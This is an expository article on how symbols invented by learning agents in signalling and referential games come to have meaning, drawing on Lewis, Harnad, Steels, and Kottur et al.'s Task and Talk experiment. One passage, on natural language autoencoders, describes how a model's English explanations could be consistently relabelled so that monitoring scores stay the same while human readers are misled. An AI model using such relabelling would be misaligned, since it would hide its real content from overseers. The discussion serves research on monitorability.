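# The grounding problem in emergent communication: how the symbols that agents learn acquire meaning

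## What does it mean for an invented symbol to be grounded?

Emergent communication is the study of signals that artificial agents develop by learning to solve tasks together. Usually two neural networks play a game repeatedly. One of them, the speaker, has information that the other, the listener, needs in order to act. The speaker can send only symbols from a short fixed list, and these symbols have no meaning when training starts. Both networks get the same reward whenever the listener acts correctly. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) notes that in the typical set-up, nobody supervises the content of the messages. Reward alone shapes the protocol, which is the whole mapping from situations to messages and from messages to actions.

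After enough rounds the listener mostly acts correctly, so the messages presumably help it. The grounding problem is the question of whether the symbols in those messages stand for anything in the agents' world, such as a colour, an object or an event, and what would make them do so. Experimenters often assume that they do. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), which uses a standard version of the game, the symbols start without meaning and "are assumed to obtain meaning and become grounded during the game".

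The field is fairly young in its present form, though the game underlying it is much older. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues reviewed 181 papers in *Emergent Language* (2024) and dated the field's surge to 2016–2018, when researchers turned from hand-built simulations to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Since then the work has spread to agents built from large language models, as in *GlossoGen* (2026).

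### Lewis's signalling game

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis set out to explain how words could have their meanings by convention. The obvious objection is that people would need a language to agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about a parliament of speechless elders meeting to decide what to call a cow. Lewis wanted an account that didn't rely on any agreement, even a tacit one.

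*Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the game that Lewis devised. Nature picks a state of the world at random. A sender observes the state and sends a signal. A receiver, who can't see the state, observes the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state. If the receiver chooses it, both players get the same payoff; otherwise, they get nothing. *Communication and Representation* (2020) illustrates the game with the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern in the tower if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere acts on what he sees.

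Two lanterns for land and one for sea would have worked just as well as the reverse. If both players swap the signals in the same way, the payoffs stay the same, and this symmetry makes the meanings conventional. Lewis called any code that always produces the right act a signalling system.

Very simple learners can find a signalling system. Skyrms gives the sender an urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. Each player decides what to do by drawing a ball from the relevant urn. When the act succeeds, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process provably converges to a signalling system with probability one. Convergence is less assured in larger games, because they have stable arrangements in which the sender uses one signal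 for several states and neither player can do better by changing alone.

Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that, on Lewis's view, a signal has no meaning beyond the shared way the two players have come to use it. If so, signals should acquire meaning as the players learn to communicate successfully. This is very nearly what happens in the lantern game, because the lanterns can only be about land and sea. The difficulty starts when objects have several properties and messages have several parts.

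### Referential games and how agents learn them

Most of this research uses the referential game, a descendant of Lewis's game. The speaker sees a target object and sends a message, and the listener must pick the target out of several candidates. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), for instance, uses 32 objects, one for each combination of eight colours and four shapes. The speaker sends two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, the listener chooses among five objects, and the reward is 1 or 0.

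In some designs, the speaker sees the wrong candidates as well as the target and can tailor its message to exclude them. In others, it sees only the target, so its message has to distinguish the target from any candidates the listener might see. In the related reconstruction game, the listener sees no candidates and must rebuild the target from the message. Some experiments, such as those in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), draw a speaker and listener from a population for each round.

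Discrete messages make the speaker harder to train. A neural network normally learns by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. But switching from symbol 0 to symbol 1 is a jump, so gradient descent can't use the listener's error directly to adjust the speaker's weights.

One way round this is a policy gradient method. The speaker gives each possible message a probability, samples one, and waits for the reward. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used the best-known such method, REINFORCE. For a speaker that sees object o and sends message m, it follows the gradient

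∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(m | o) ]

where J is the expected reward, R is the reward received in a round, π(m | o) is the probability of sending m on seeing o, and E is an average over many sampled rounds. Messages that preceded a positive reward become more likely. Kottur and colleagues paid 1 for a right answer and −10 for a wrong one, so failed exchanges also became less likely. Each agent treats the other as part of its environment.

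The alternative is to make the jump smooth during training. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to the speaker's score for each symbol, then turns the scores into a blend with most of its weight on one symbol and a little on the rest. Because the blend changes smoothly with the scores, the listener's error can flow back into the speaker. A temperature setting controls how close the blend comes to a single symbol, and after training the speaker sends single symbols. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) lists several referential games that used a smooth approximation of this general kind. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) instead uses vector quantisation, which replaces the speaker's continuous output with the nearest entry in a learned list.

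These methods adjust the speaker's behaviour according to how well the listener then performs. None of them contains anything about colours or shapes.

### A world of four objects

A world with only four objects shows how much this leaves open. The objects are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Each message is two symbols long and each symbol is 0 or 1, so the possible messages are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The listener sees all four objects in shuffled order.

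Suppose each agent keeps a table of scores, all zero at the start, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function (raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total). At first, the speaker is equally likely to send any message, and the listener is equally likely to pick any object. The target is the blue circle. By chance, the speaker sends 10 and the listener picks the blue circle, so both get a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple, REINFORCE adds 0.75 to the speaker's score for sending 10 when it sees a blue circle and subtracts 0.25 from its scores for the other three messages. This raises the probability of sending 10 from 25% to about 48%. The listener's probability of picking the blue circle when it receives 10 rises by the same amount. If the listener had picked the red square, the reward would have been 0 and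 the scores would not have changed.

Over thousands of rounds like this, the pair can learn a code that never fails. There are 24 ways to give four objects four different messages, and all of them earn full reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which one the pair learns. Codes A and B below are two of them. Code C isn't, because it gives two objects the same message.

| Object | Code A | Code B | Code C |
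|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| Red square | 01 | 01 | 00 |
| Blue circle | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Blue square | 11 | 10 | 11 |

### Properties that come apart

**Usefulness** is the easiest property to measure. A code is useful if the listener does better with the messages than without them. The listener is right every time under codes A and B and half the time under code C, compared with a quarter of the time by guessing. Accuracy has to be compared with guessing because, if the blue circle were the target in nine rounds out of ten, a listener could score 90% by ignoring the messages and always picking the blue circle.

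**Grounding** is a tie between a symbol and identifiable objects, properties or events in the agents' world. Kottur and colleagues define it as mapping words to physical concepts. Code C is mediocre for this task, but it is grounded because 00 goes with red and 11 with blue. Skyrms describes a more extreme case, in which the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver always responds with the wrong act. The signals carry as much information about the state as possible, but the payoff is zero.

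Symbols can also be tied to something other than the objects. If both agents see the same four photographs of the objects, the speaker could report how bright the corner pixels are, and if the photographs differ there, the listener will pick the right one every time. But the code would fail with new photographs of the same objects, because its symbols are tied to pixel brightness. We therefore need to ask what a symbol is grounded in, as well as whether it is grounded.

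In code B, each whole message picks out one object, so the messages are grounded. The second symbol has no simple meaning on its own, because 1 goes with squares when the object is red and with circles when it is blue. One could say that 1 means "red square or blue circle", but people would be unlikely to name such a property. Whether code B counts as grounded depends on whether one looks at whole messages or their parts, and papers that report "grounded" symbols don't always apply the term to the same unit.

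The second symbol of code B lacks **consistency**. A consistent symbol keeps its meaning across contexts, turns and speakers. Code A is consistent only if we count a digit together with its place as one symbol, since 0 means red in first place and circle in second, just as the 2 in 25 and the 2 in 52 stand for different amounts. Peters and colleagues argue that even a grounded and compositional language loses its value if its words lack consistent literal meanings.

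Reward doesn't always penalise agents for lacking a shared code. If one speaker uses code A and another uses code A with every digit flipped, a listener that can tell them apart will never make a mistake. If it can't, and the two speak equally often, its success drops to one half. The pressure towards a shared code here therefore depends on whether the listener can identify the speaker, which has nothing to do with the objects. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) explicitly separates the two questions, examining whether a new word can become a stable mapping over perception that a whole group shares, rather than whether agents can invent some protocol that solves a task.

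**Compositionality** means that the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. In code A, the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape. In *Visually Grounded Language Learning*, Suglia, Konstas and Lemon (2023) give the example of someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra, and who could identify one from the description "horse with stripes". Similarly, if the agents train on every object except the blue square, one can predict its message in code A, 11, from the symbols for blue and square. The same method in code B, taking 1 for blue and 1 for square, also gives 11, but that message already belongs to the blue circle.

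Only 8 of the 24 perfect codes are compositional in this way, with one place for colour and the other for shape. With a third two-way property, such as size, and a third binary symbol, there are 40,320 perfect codes, of which 48, or one in 840, are compositional. Training doesn't choose codes uniformly at random, so these proportions aren't the odds that agents will find a compositional code, but they show that perfect success does little to narrow down which code the agents have learned.

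A grounded code need not have **agreement with a human language**. Code A has all the properties discussed so far, but an English speaker couldn't read it without the key. It would be just as grounded if the agents printed "blue" for red things and "red" for blue ones, although it would then mislead anyone who read it as English. Denamganaï proves a similar result for pairs of models in which one writes an English explanation of a language model's internal state and the other reconstructs the state from that text. If the first model relabels its words consistently and the second undoes the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the text as ordinary English finds different claims in it. A code may also divide the world into categories that no human language has. Peters and colleagues allow for this in theory, but say it is hard to measure because the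 available measures compare an invented language with human concepts.

### Two senses of grounding

The word "grounding" has a second use, which causes much confusion. In *Grounding as a side-effect of grounding*, Larsson distinguishes symbol grounding, the process of connecting symbols to perception and the world, from communicative (or conversational) grounding, the process by which partners in a dialogue add to what they both take as understood. Someone who says "the blue one?" and waits for a nod is engaged in communicative grounding. Code A is grounded in the symbol grounding sense. That term comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own.

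Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five senses of "grounding" in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Writers use the word for reference to the world and for common ground between speakers, but also for links from concepts to sensory and motor representations, from words to other words, and from words to a database of facts.

Papers differ on how separate the two main senses of grounding are. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) treats building common ground as the broader notion, which includes linking words to images or other context. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats them as distinct processes that can support each other. For example, if one person points at a flower during a conversation and says it's a dahlia, the other learns a word tied to something seen. For invented codes it seems safer to keep the two senses apart, because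 either can occur without the other. In a one-shot referential game the listener has no way to answer, so the agents may end up with well-grounded symbols but no conversational grounding. Conversely, two agents that can answer each other might acknowledge every message even though one ties 0 to red and the other ties it to blue.

Task reward directly reinforces only usefulness. Codes A and B receive the same reward, so its size can't explain why agents settle on A. Peters and colleagues warn that encouraging communication alone can produce gibberish that still helps with the task. This raises the question of which of the other properties emerge when only usefulness is rewarded, and which need something more, such as a smaller vocabulary, an extra training signal or a partner that can reply.

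## Does the symbol grounding problem apply to languages that agents invent?

Calling code A grounded assumes that a symbol inside a machine can be about something. The best-known challenge to that assumption is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990). Harnad was attacking the view, then prevalent in cognitive science, that thought consists of manipulating symbols by rules. He wasn't thinking of agents that invent their own codes, so it isn't obvious that his argument applies to the agents in a signalling game.

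### Harnad's argument

The argument starts from the idea of a symbol system, which has tokens with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules for combining them based only on those shapes. People can interpret the whole system as being about something. For example, a program that derives "Rex barks" from "Rex is a dog" and "every dog barks" would work equally well if someone replaced "dog" with "glim" throughout, because its rules depend on the word's shape, not on anything about dogs.

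Harnad drew on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room with instructions for handling Chinese characters, which he can't read. He follows the instructions to reply to the characters he receives, and people outside can't tell his replies from a native speaker's. Searle would be doing everything a computer does and would still understand no Chinese, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand it either. Harnad concluded that the symbols have meaning only because people outside the room supply it, as readers do for the words in a book. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the two men used the thought experiment for different purposes. Searle doubted that any computer could understand, including one that ran a neural network. Harnad asked the narrower question of how symbols could have a meaning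 that doesn't depend on an interpreter, and he thought this question had an answer.

Harnad illustrates the problem with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage to learn Chinese from it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, much as scholars do when they decipher dead languages. Someone with no first language would look up characters and only ever find more characters. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic machine is in this second position.

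Harnad thought that attaching a camera to a symbol system would leave most of the grounding problem unsolved, because the system would still have to work out which things in the camera's view each symbol refers to. He considered that task nearly the whole problem of cognition.

Harnad's remedy grounds symbols in two kinds of representation. An iconic representation is an internal copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape that a horse projects onto the retina. By comparing these copies, a system can tell whether two views differ and by how much. But icons blend into one another, so they don't mark the boundary between horses and donkeys. The system also needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. He suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback. The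 system then attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them.

Harnad thought names alone were not enough. A system that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears has only "an inert taxonomy". It must also combine names into descriptions. In his example, "zebra" is grounded through "horse" and "stripes", which are each connected to perception. To pass his behavioural test, a system must discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

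Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this scheme links some internal representations to others but doesn't explain how any of them comes to be about the world. Harnad argued that the link to objects is causal and comes from a history of interacting with them. He conceded that an icon by itself doesn't mean its object, just as the image in a camera doesn't. His account of meaning therefore depends mostly on that history, which he described only in outline.

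### What changes when agents invent the signs

An agent in a referential game isn't clearly in the position of the dictionary reader, because it isn't given symbols that already have meanings for it to discover. The survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) argues that Harnad's problem rests on a mistake inherited from symbolic AI, which is to design a system of symbols first and then look for a way to connect it to the world. If the symbols instead develop through an agent's interactions with the world, one could argue that they don't need to be connected to it afterwards.

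Whether this is right depends on what the speaker receives. In the game with four objects, suppose the program presents a blue circle to the speaker as the pair (1, 0), where the first digit gives the colour and the second the shape. The speaker learns to answer (1, 0) with the message 10, which is a rule from symbols to symbols. If the designer had decided that the first digit stood for size and the second for temperature, every number in the training run would have been the same and the agents would have learned the same code, but the designer would read 10 as "large and cold". Only the designer's notes link the first digit to colour. As in Harnad's dictionary, these agents' symbols are connected only to other symbols, even though the agents invented some of them.

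With a camera, the designer can't choose what the readings stand for. Light from a blue object causes them, and relabelling them as sizes doesn't change that. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) note in *Models of symbol emergence in communication* that agents can win guessing games even on images of random noise, so a camera doesn't settle what the messages are about. But it does let symbols connect to something other than more symbols, so the boldest claim for invented languages comes from robotics.

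### Robots that name colours

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Luc Steels (2008) made the claim in the title outright. He had by then spent about a decade on robot language games. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) is a book about one of the earliest of these experiments, in which agents used two swivelling cameras to look at geometric shapes of different sizes and colours and played language games about them. Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, count it among the pioneering studies of its kind.

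For Steels, a symbol is grounded if the agent has a method for deciding which things it applies to, such as a classifier that runs on sensor data. By that standard, the robot Shakey already had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. It could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its programmers had worked out in advance what "big" and "pyramid" meant in terms of its sensors. Steels thought Searle's criticism was justified on this point, and that it also applied to robots that learn words from labelled examples, because people choose the examples and supply the words. A real solution would need robots that set up the categories, the words and the links between them on their own.

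His main example is a colour guessing game. Two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it, and one of them, the speaker, picks a sample, such as a red one next to a green and a blue. The robots start with no colour categories. Each category is a prototype, which is a point in colour space, with a region around it. A category distinguishes the chosen sample if that sample falls inside the region and the others fall outside. If the speaker has no such category, it adds a new prototype and adjusts the boundaries in later rounds.

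Next the speaker picks a word for the category or, if it has none, makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". The hearer retrieves the category it associates with "wabado" and points to the sample that fits. If the speaker had chosen that sample, both robots raise the score of the link between word and category and lower the scores of competing links. If not, they lower the score of the link they used. A hearer that has never heard the word guesses its meaning from the feedback after the failed round.

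Robots use successful words more often, which makes those words more successful still. In a population of 20 agents, this process led to a shared vocabulary and almost total success. Agents also score their colour categories by success in the game, so their categories grew more alike. Agents that only practised telling samples apart, without naming them, also succeeded at that task, but their categories varied much more from one agent to the next.

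Steels takes the rising success rate as the objective test of his claim, because agents with uncoordinated words and categories would do no better than chance. But success alone shows only that the words are useful. The design of the game is better evidence, because agents link each word to a colour category and use that category to pick out a sample. The categories contain only colour, so the words can refer to little else.

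Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, wrote that simulations of the colour game had all the right components but "put together wrongly". He objected that colours are not typical categories and that there is more to language than naming. This is close to his earlier complaint about the inert taxonomy, since a robot that can call a sample "wabado" can't yet tell another robot what a zebra looks like.

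### What the designers put in

Steels's claim also faces an earlier objection. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions and rejected all of them. They judged each by what they call the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, an agent may start with computing power, sensors and learning procedures, but not with anything that already carries meaning, and nobody may give it such a thing later.

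They argue that Harnad's scheme fails this condition. A network that learns "horse" from labelled examples gets the category from whoever chose the labels. A network that learns without labels still needs built-in biases, and a person has to check whether its groupings make sense. Evolving the agents doesn't help either, because a programmer writes the fitness formula that determines which of them survive.

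Taddeo and Floridi also examined Paul Vogt's version of a guessing game for robots. They objected that the game only spreads words that already have a meaning for each robot, and wrote that adding players is like adding people who must all learn Chinese from the same dictionary. That comparison seems unfair to robots with cameras, which, by Taddeo and Floridi's own description of the game, form categories from what they see before they name anything. Their criticism is stronger when they quote Vogt as writing that he would assume that robots able to construct symbols do so meaningfully, since this assumes the point in dispute.

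Zubek and colleagues raise a different worry, that in most models researchers define the symbols in advance, as discrete tokens in a channel reserved for communication. These models therefore don't address how a noise or a movement becomes a repeatable sign. Zubek and colleagues also criticise what they call the mapping metaphor, which reduces meaning to a lookup from signals to referents. A beckoning gesture, for example, has a use but doesn't label an object. In a simulation by Loula and colleagues, modelled on vervet monkeys, creatures that heard an alarm call at first looked around for a predator. Once they had learned the calls well, they fled, hid or climbed a tree immediately. A list that pairs calls with predators would leave out this change in the calls' effect.

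Grouchy and colleagues built one of the few models that avoid most of these criticisms. Their robots can't see each other, but each hears a continuous signal from any robot nearby. When two robots meet, they combine their control programs to produce an offspring, so robots that find each other faster leave more descendants. Most populations evolved signals that matched a robot's position along one dimension of the space. In some, each robot's signal later came to depend on the other's. This helped the two meet, but such signals are hard to describe with a list of referents.

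The table compares what the designers and the agents contributed in three games.

| Game | Who chose the categories? | Who chose the reward? | Who chose the alphabet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects, presented as pairs of digits | The designer, who set one digit for colour and one for shape | The designer | The designer, who allowed two symbols, each 0 or 1 |
| Steels's colour guessing game | The agents drew the boundaries, but the designer made colour the subject | The designer | The agents made up the words from syllables |
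| Grouchy and colleagues' robots | Nobody, since the signals vary continuously | Nobody set a score, but the designer decided that meeting produces offspring | Nobody, although the designer provided the channel |

People shaped the colour categories of Steels's robots more than his account suggests. His group could steer the categories by choosing the samples, since showing the robots only blue samples leads to fine distinctions among blues. Zubek and colleagues report that in the simulated version, the agents received colours as coordinates in CIE LAB, a standard colour space whose distances are meant to match perceived differences, so the simulation built in some aspects of human colour vision from the start. Still, nobody gave the agents the boundaries between colours or the names for them.

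Even for the robots that must find each other, a programmer decided that meeting leads to offspring. On a strict reading of Taddeo and Floridi's condition, that may disqualify them. But then it is hard to see what could pass, since animals didn't choose their senses or needs either; natural selection gave them both. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that natural selection has no purposes, whereas a programmer picks a fitness formula with a result in mind. The disagreement is therefore about whether it matters who arranged the conditions under which a sign acquired its use. If it is enough that nobody supplied the signs' meanings in advance, the colour game does fairly well and the game with pairs of digits does badly.

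### Meaning as the use that training selected

Function-based theories of meaning give a reason to think that it doesn't matter who arranged the conditions. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, philosophers of cognitive science broadly agree that meaning has two ingredients. The first is information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and a system can use that link to guide its behaviour. But information alone doesn't explain how a state can misrepresent something. The second ingredient is a history of selection or learning that gives the state a function. For example, evolution kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. When one of them fires with no edge present, it fails to perform its function and so misrepresents the scene.

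A signalling game shows the difference. Suppose two agents have learned code A, in which 10 goes with the blue circle, and a fault then makes the speaker occasionally send 10 for the red square. Out of 100 uses of 10, 95 follow a blue circle and 5 follow a red square. Zubek and colleagues describe an account, due to Skyrms, on which an observer reads a signal's descriptive meaning from the probability of each state given the signal. On that account, 10 means a 95% chance of a blue circle and a 5% chance of a red square, and none of the 100 uses is a mistake. On a function-based account, 10 means the blue circle, because the agents were rewarded when that message led the listener to the blue circle, so the five uses for the red square are errors.

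On this view, messages in an invented code could be true or false even if no person ever read them. They could have meaning even though a designer chose the reward, because their meaning would come from what training selected them to do. But when agents receive pairs of digits, training selects their messages for tracking digits in a computer's memory, so the messages would be about those digits and not about colours.

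Selection can also leave a message's meaning unclear. If every blue object in the training photographs stood against a dark background, we couldn't tell from the rewards whether training selected a message for tracking the colour or the background. Even when a whole message has a function, each of its parts may not, as code B illustrates. And Coelho Mollo and Millière say that grounded internal states probably wouldn't be enough for understanding.

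### Language models and new words

Unlike agents that invent a language, language models start with an enormous amount of human text and, in the simplest case, nothing else. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that such a model can't learn meaning from form alone. In their thought experiment, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never come across the things they talk about, so its replies seem to have only the meaning that the islanders read into them.

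Bender and Koller expected a question like how to build a coconut catapult to expose the octopus. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. They therefore assume that the islanders might never notice, and ask whether flawless replies would mean anything. Harnad had argued in a 1990 footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would help the learner no more than the dictionary did. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* similarly treats text as no more grounded than any other symbols. But Harnad added that this is a problem for theories of the mind. If symbols alone can do everything engineers want from a machine, he saw no reason to demand that they have a meaning of their own.

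Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version of the puzzle the vector grounding problem. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that training adjusts according to the contexts where the word appears. Unlike "glim", these vectors aren't arbitrary. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed GPT-3 which mixtures of red, green and blue light some colour words correspond to, written as codes, and it did well at producing codes for other colour words. So the relations among the words seem to match the relations among the colours. But this resemblance doesn't make the words refer to colours, because many systems of words could be equally coherent, and something has to connect one of them to this world.

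Adding pictures wouldn't necessarily connect symbols to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that learns from complete recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would be very good at predicting the next few seconds of a recording, but it would still have access only to recordings. They instead explain grounding through causal history, and suggest that some text-only models already have the right kind, particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's judgements of its answers. On a function-based account, much then depends on what those people reward, since training will select for answers that merely sound right if people prefer them.

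None of this shows whether a language model can ground a word that its training text doesn't contain. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that had to name computer-generated images of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts. Each agent combined a text-only language model, a private memory and CLIP, a network that places images and English text in a shared space so that matching images and text lie close together. In every round, a speaker chose an image and gave it an invented word. A hearer saw the same image and chose a word from its own vocabulary. The round succeeded if the two words matched, and both agents then updated their confidence in their words.

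Five agents with five images first succeeded in round 35, last failed in about round 165, and ended with one shared word per image. Groups of every size tested, up to 20 agents and ten images, reached 95% consensus. Two agents with three images needed about 16 rounds on average to reach it, and 20 agents with ten images needed about 4,570. The system also linked each new word to the English words nearest to its image in CLIP's space, to give people some idea of what it named.

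The agents agreed on new words for things that have no name, which the octopus could not do. But they perceived the images through CLIP, which was frozen before the game began, so their words rest on distinctions that CLIP had learned from pictures and human captions. Taddeo and Floridi would call that meaning from outside. Unlike the hearer in Steels's game, the hearer here didn't have to use the word to find anything, so a population that used a single word for everything would satisfy the matching rule, although most runs ended with as many words as images. And because speaker and hearer looked at the same picture, a match doesn't show that they would use the word for the same creature seen from behind. Taddeo and Floridi raised a similar doubt about Kismet, a robot head that learned "green" from a trainer who held up a green object. They argued that the word might be only a name for that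 object, as Blackie might be for a black dog.

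## Why does success in a dialogue not force agents to ground their words?

By 2017, several groups had reported that agents trained only to win a shared game had invented grounded languages that people could interpret. Kottur and colleagues suspected that these reports made grounding look easier than it is. They built a small question-and-answer game, Task and Talk, and varied how much freedom the agents had. The agents learned to win every version, but single symbols came to stand for colours, shapes and styles only in the most restricted one. The claim that success in a dialogue doesn't ground words by itself goes back largely to this experiment.

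### Task and Talk

The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours (blue, purple, green and red), four shapes (triangle, square, circle and star) and four styles (dotted, filled, dashed and solid). One agent, the answerer, sees one object, say a green dotted square. The other, the questioner, can't see the object, and its task is to find out two of the object's attributes in a given order, say colour and then style. There are six such tasks, and the answerer doesn't know which one the questioner has. The questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one, and then they repeat this exchange once. Finally, the questioner names two values, and in this example "green, dotted" would win.

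Each agent therefore knows something that the other needs. If the answerer knew the task, it could report the two values, and the questioner would never have to speak. Neither agent has a camera, and the answerer receives its object as three labels. Only the designers' notes connect these labels to real colours, as with the pairs of digits in the four-object world. The experiment can test only whether the agents' symbols match the attributes in the description.

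Both agents get 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise, with no credit for getting one of them right. If they win a share p of their games, their average reward is

p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

which is negative until they win ten games out of eleven. Kottur and colleagues settled on these values because training converged faster with them. They trained the agents on about 80% of the objects and kept the rest for testing. Each test object had a familiar colour, shape and style, but in a combination that the agents hadn't met.

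The three versions of the game differ in how many symbols the agents have and in whether the answerer can remember the first round when it replies in the second.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Training objects, both values right | New objects, both values right | New objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
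| 3 | 4 | Removed | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

For comparison, a questioner that guessed at random among the four values of each attribute would get both right 6% of the time and at least one right 44% of the time.

### How the agents won

With 64 symbols each, the agents built a codebook. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to identify the whole object. In one run, the replies 14 then 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 then 1. Such synonyms were possible because two replies can form 64 × 64 = 4,096 different sequences, and there are only 64 objects. The questioner, which still had its task in memory, looked up the sequence and read off the two values it wanted. This is Lewis's signalling game again, and hardly a dialogue. The codebook had no agreed entries for new objects.

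The agents still didn't ground their words when the questioner had just enough symbols to name the 3 attributes and the answerer had just enough to name the 12 values. The questioner used its first symbol to announce the whole task: Y for colour and shape in either order, X for shape and style, and Z for colour and style. Its second question followed no consistent pattern. The answerer then had to identify one of only 16 pairs of values, and it could use any of 12 × 12 = 144 sequences of replies to do so. Kottur and colleagues call the result set partitioning.

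Each sequence then stands for a pair of values, but the single symbols in it have no fixed meaning. In a made-up example, the answerer might respond to Y with "5, 9" for a red triangle, "5, 2" for a blue square and "7, 9" for a green star. The 9 appears in the sequences for both the red triangle and the green star, although they share neither color nor shape. After Z, "5, 9" might instead stand for something blue and dotted.

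For the last version, the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and reset its internal state before each round, so that it couldn't tell the first question from the second. This time the questioner used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. The answerer's replies had these meanings:

| Question | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
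| X | Blue | Purple | Green | Red |
| Y | Triangle | Square | Circle | Star |
| Z | Dotted | Filled | Dashed | Solid |

Suppose the object is a red filled square and the task is to name its shape and then its colour. The questioner sends Y and gets 2, sends X and gets 4, and answers "square, red". With this table, anyone can predict the dialogue for an object the agents have never seen, which is impossible with a codebook.

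For a blue solid triangle and the same task, both replies are 1, which means "triangle" the first time and "blue" the second. Some sharing is unavoidable because four symbols must cover twelve values. The replies are consistent only if we count a question and its answer as one unit, much as we had to count a digit together with its place in code A. The questioner asked for the shape first even when its task listed the colour first, then put the values in the right order at the end.

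Kottur and colleagues also traced when each meaning appeared. By about the 20th training epoch, the questioner had settled on its opening question for five of the six tasks. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80% over the 25 epochs in which most of the meanings became fixed. The questioner found a separate opening question for the sixth task, style and then colour, only around epoch 170, and training converged immediately afterwards. In this version of the game, the agents received more reward as their symbols became grounded. In the other two versions, they reached 100% accuracy on the training objects without grounding their symbols.

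### What 78 test cases can show

The accuracies on new objects come from only 78 test cases. Kottur's released code, *dataloader.py*, puts 51 objects in the training set and 13 in the test set, and each object has six tasks. The agents got both values right in 20, 30 and 58 cases, and at least one right in 62, 69 and 74. These counts reproduce every published percentage except one: 69 out of 78 is 88.46%, which rounds to 88.5%, not the published 88.4%. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) report 12 test objects in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, but that would make 72 cases, and no whole number out of 72 gives 25.6%.

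Each case changes a score by 1.3 percentage points. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 17% to 36% for the 64-symbol version, 28% to 50% for the version with 12 answers, and 64% to 83% for the version without memory. The memoryless version's high score is unlikely to be due to chance in which cases were tested, but the difference between 25.6% and 38.5% could well be. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases aren't independent. Six of them share each object, and "colour, then shape" requires the same information as "shape, then colour".

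Cogswell and colleagues criticise the original experiment for not reporting how much its results vary between training runs or random choices of test objects. They found that the variation was considerable.

Their other criticism is that the test was too easy, because agents can pass it without a separate symbol for each value. This makes the 38.5% score puzzling. Set partitioning, in which the answerer has one sequence for each pair of values, should work on new combinations, although Kottur and colleagues say it fails on them because it isn't compositional. Asked for the colour and shape of an unfamiliar red filled triangle, the answerer need only send what it already sends for a red dotted triangle. There are 48 pairs of values, and when 13 of the 64 objects are left out at random, the chance that at least one pair is missing from training is only about 5%. An answerer that consistently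 used one sequence per pair would therefore have scored close to 100%, so the agents must have learned a less consistent code, in which the attribute that nobody had asked about still affected the replies.

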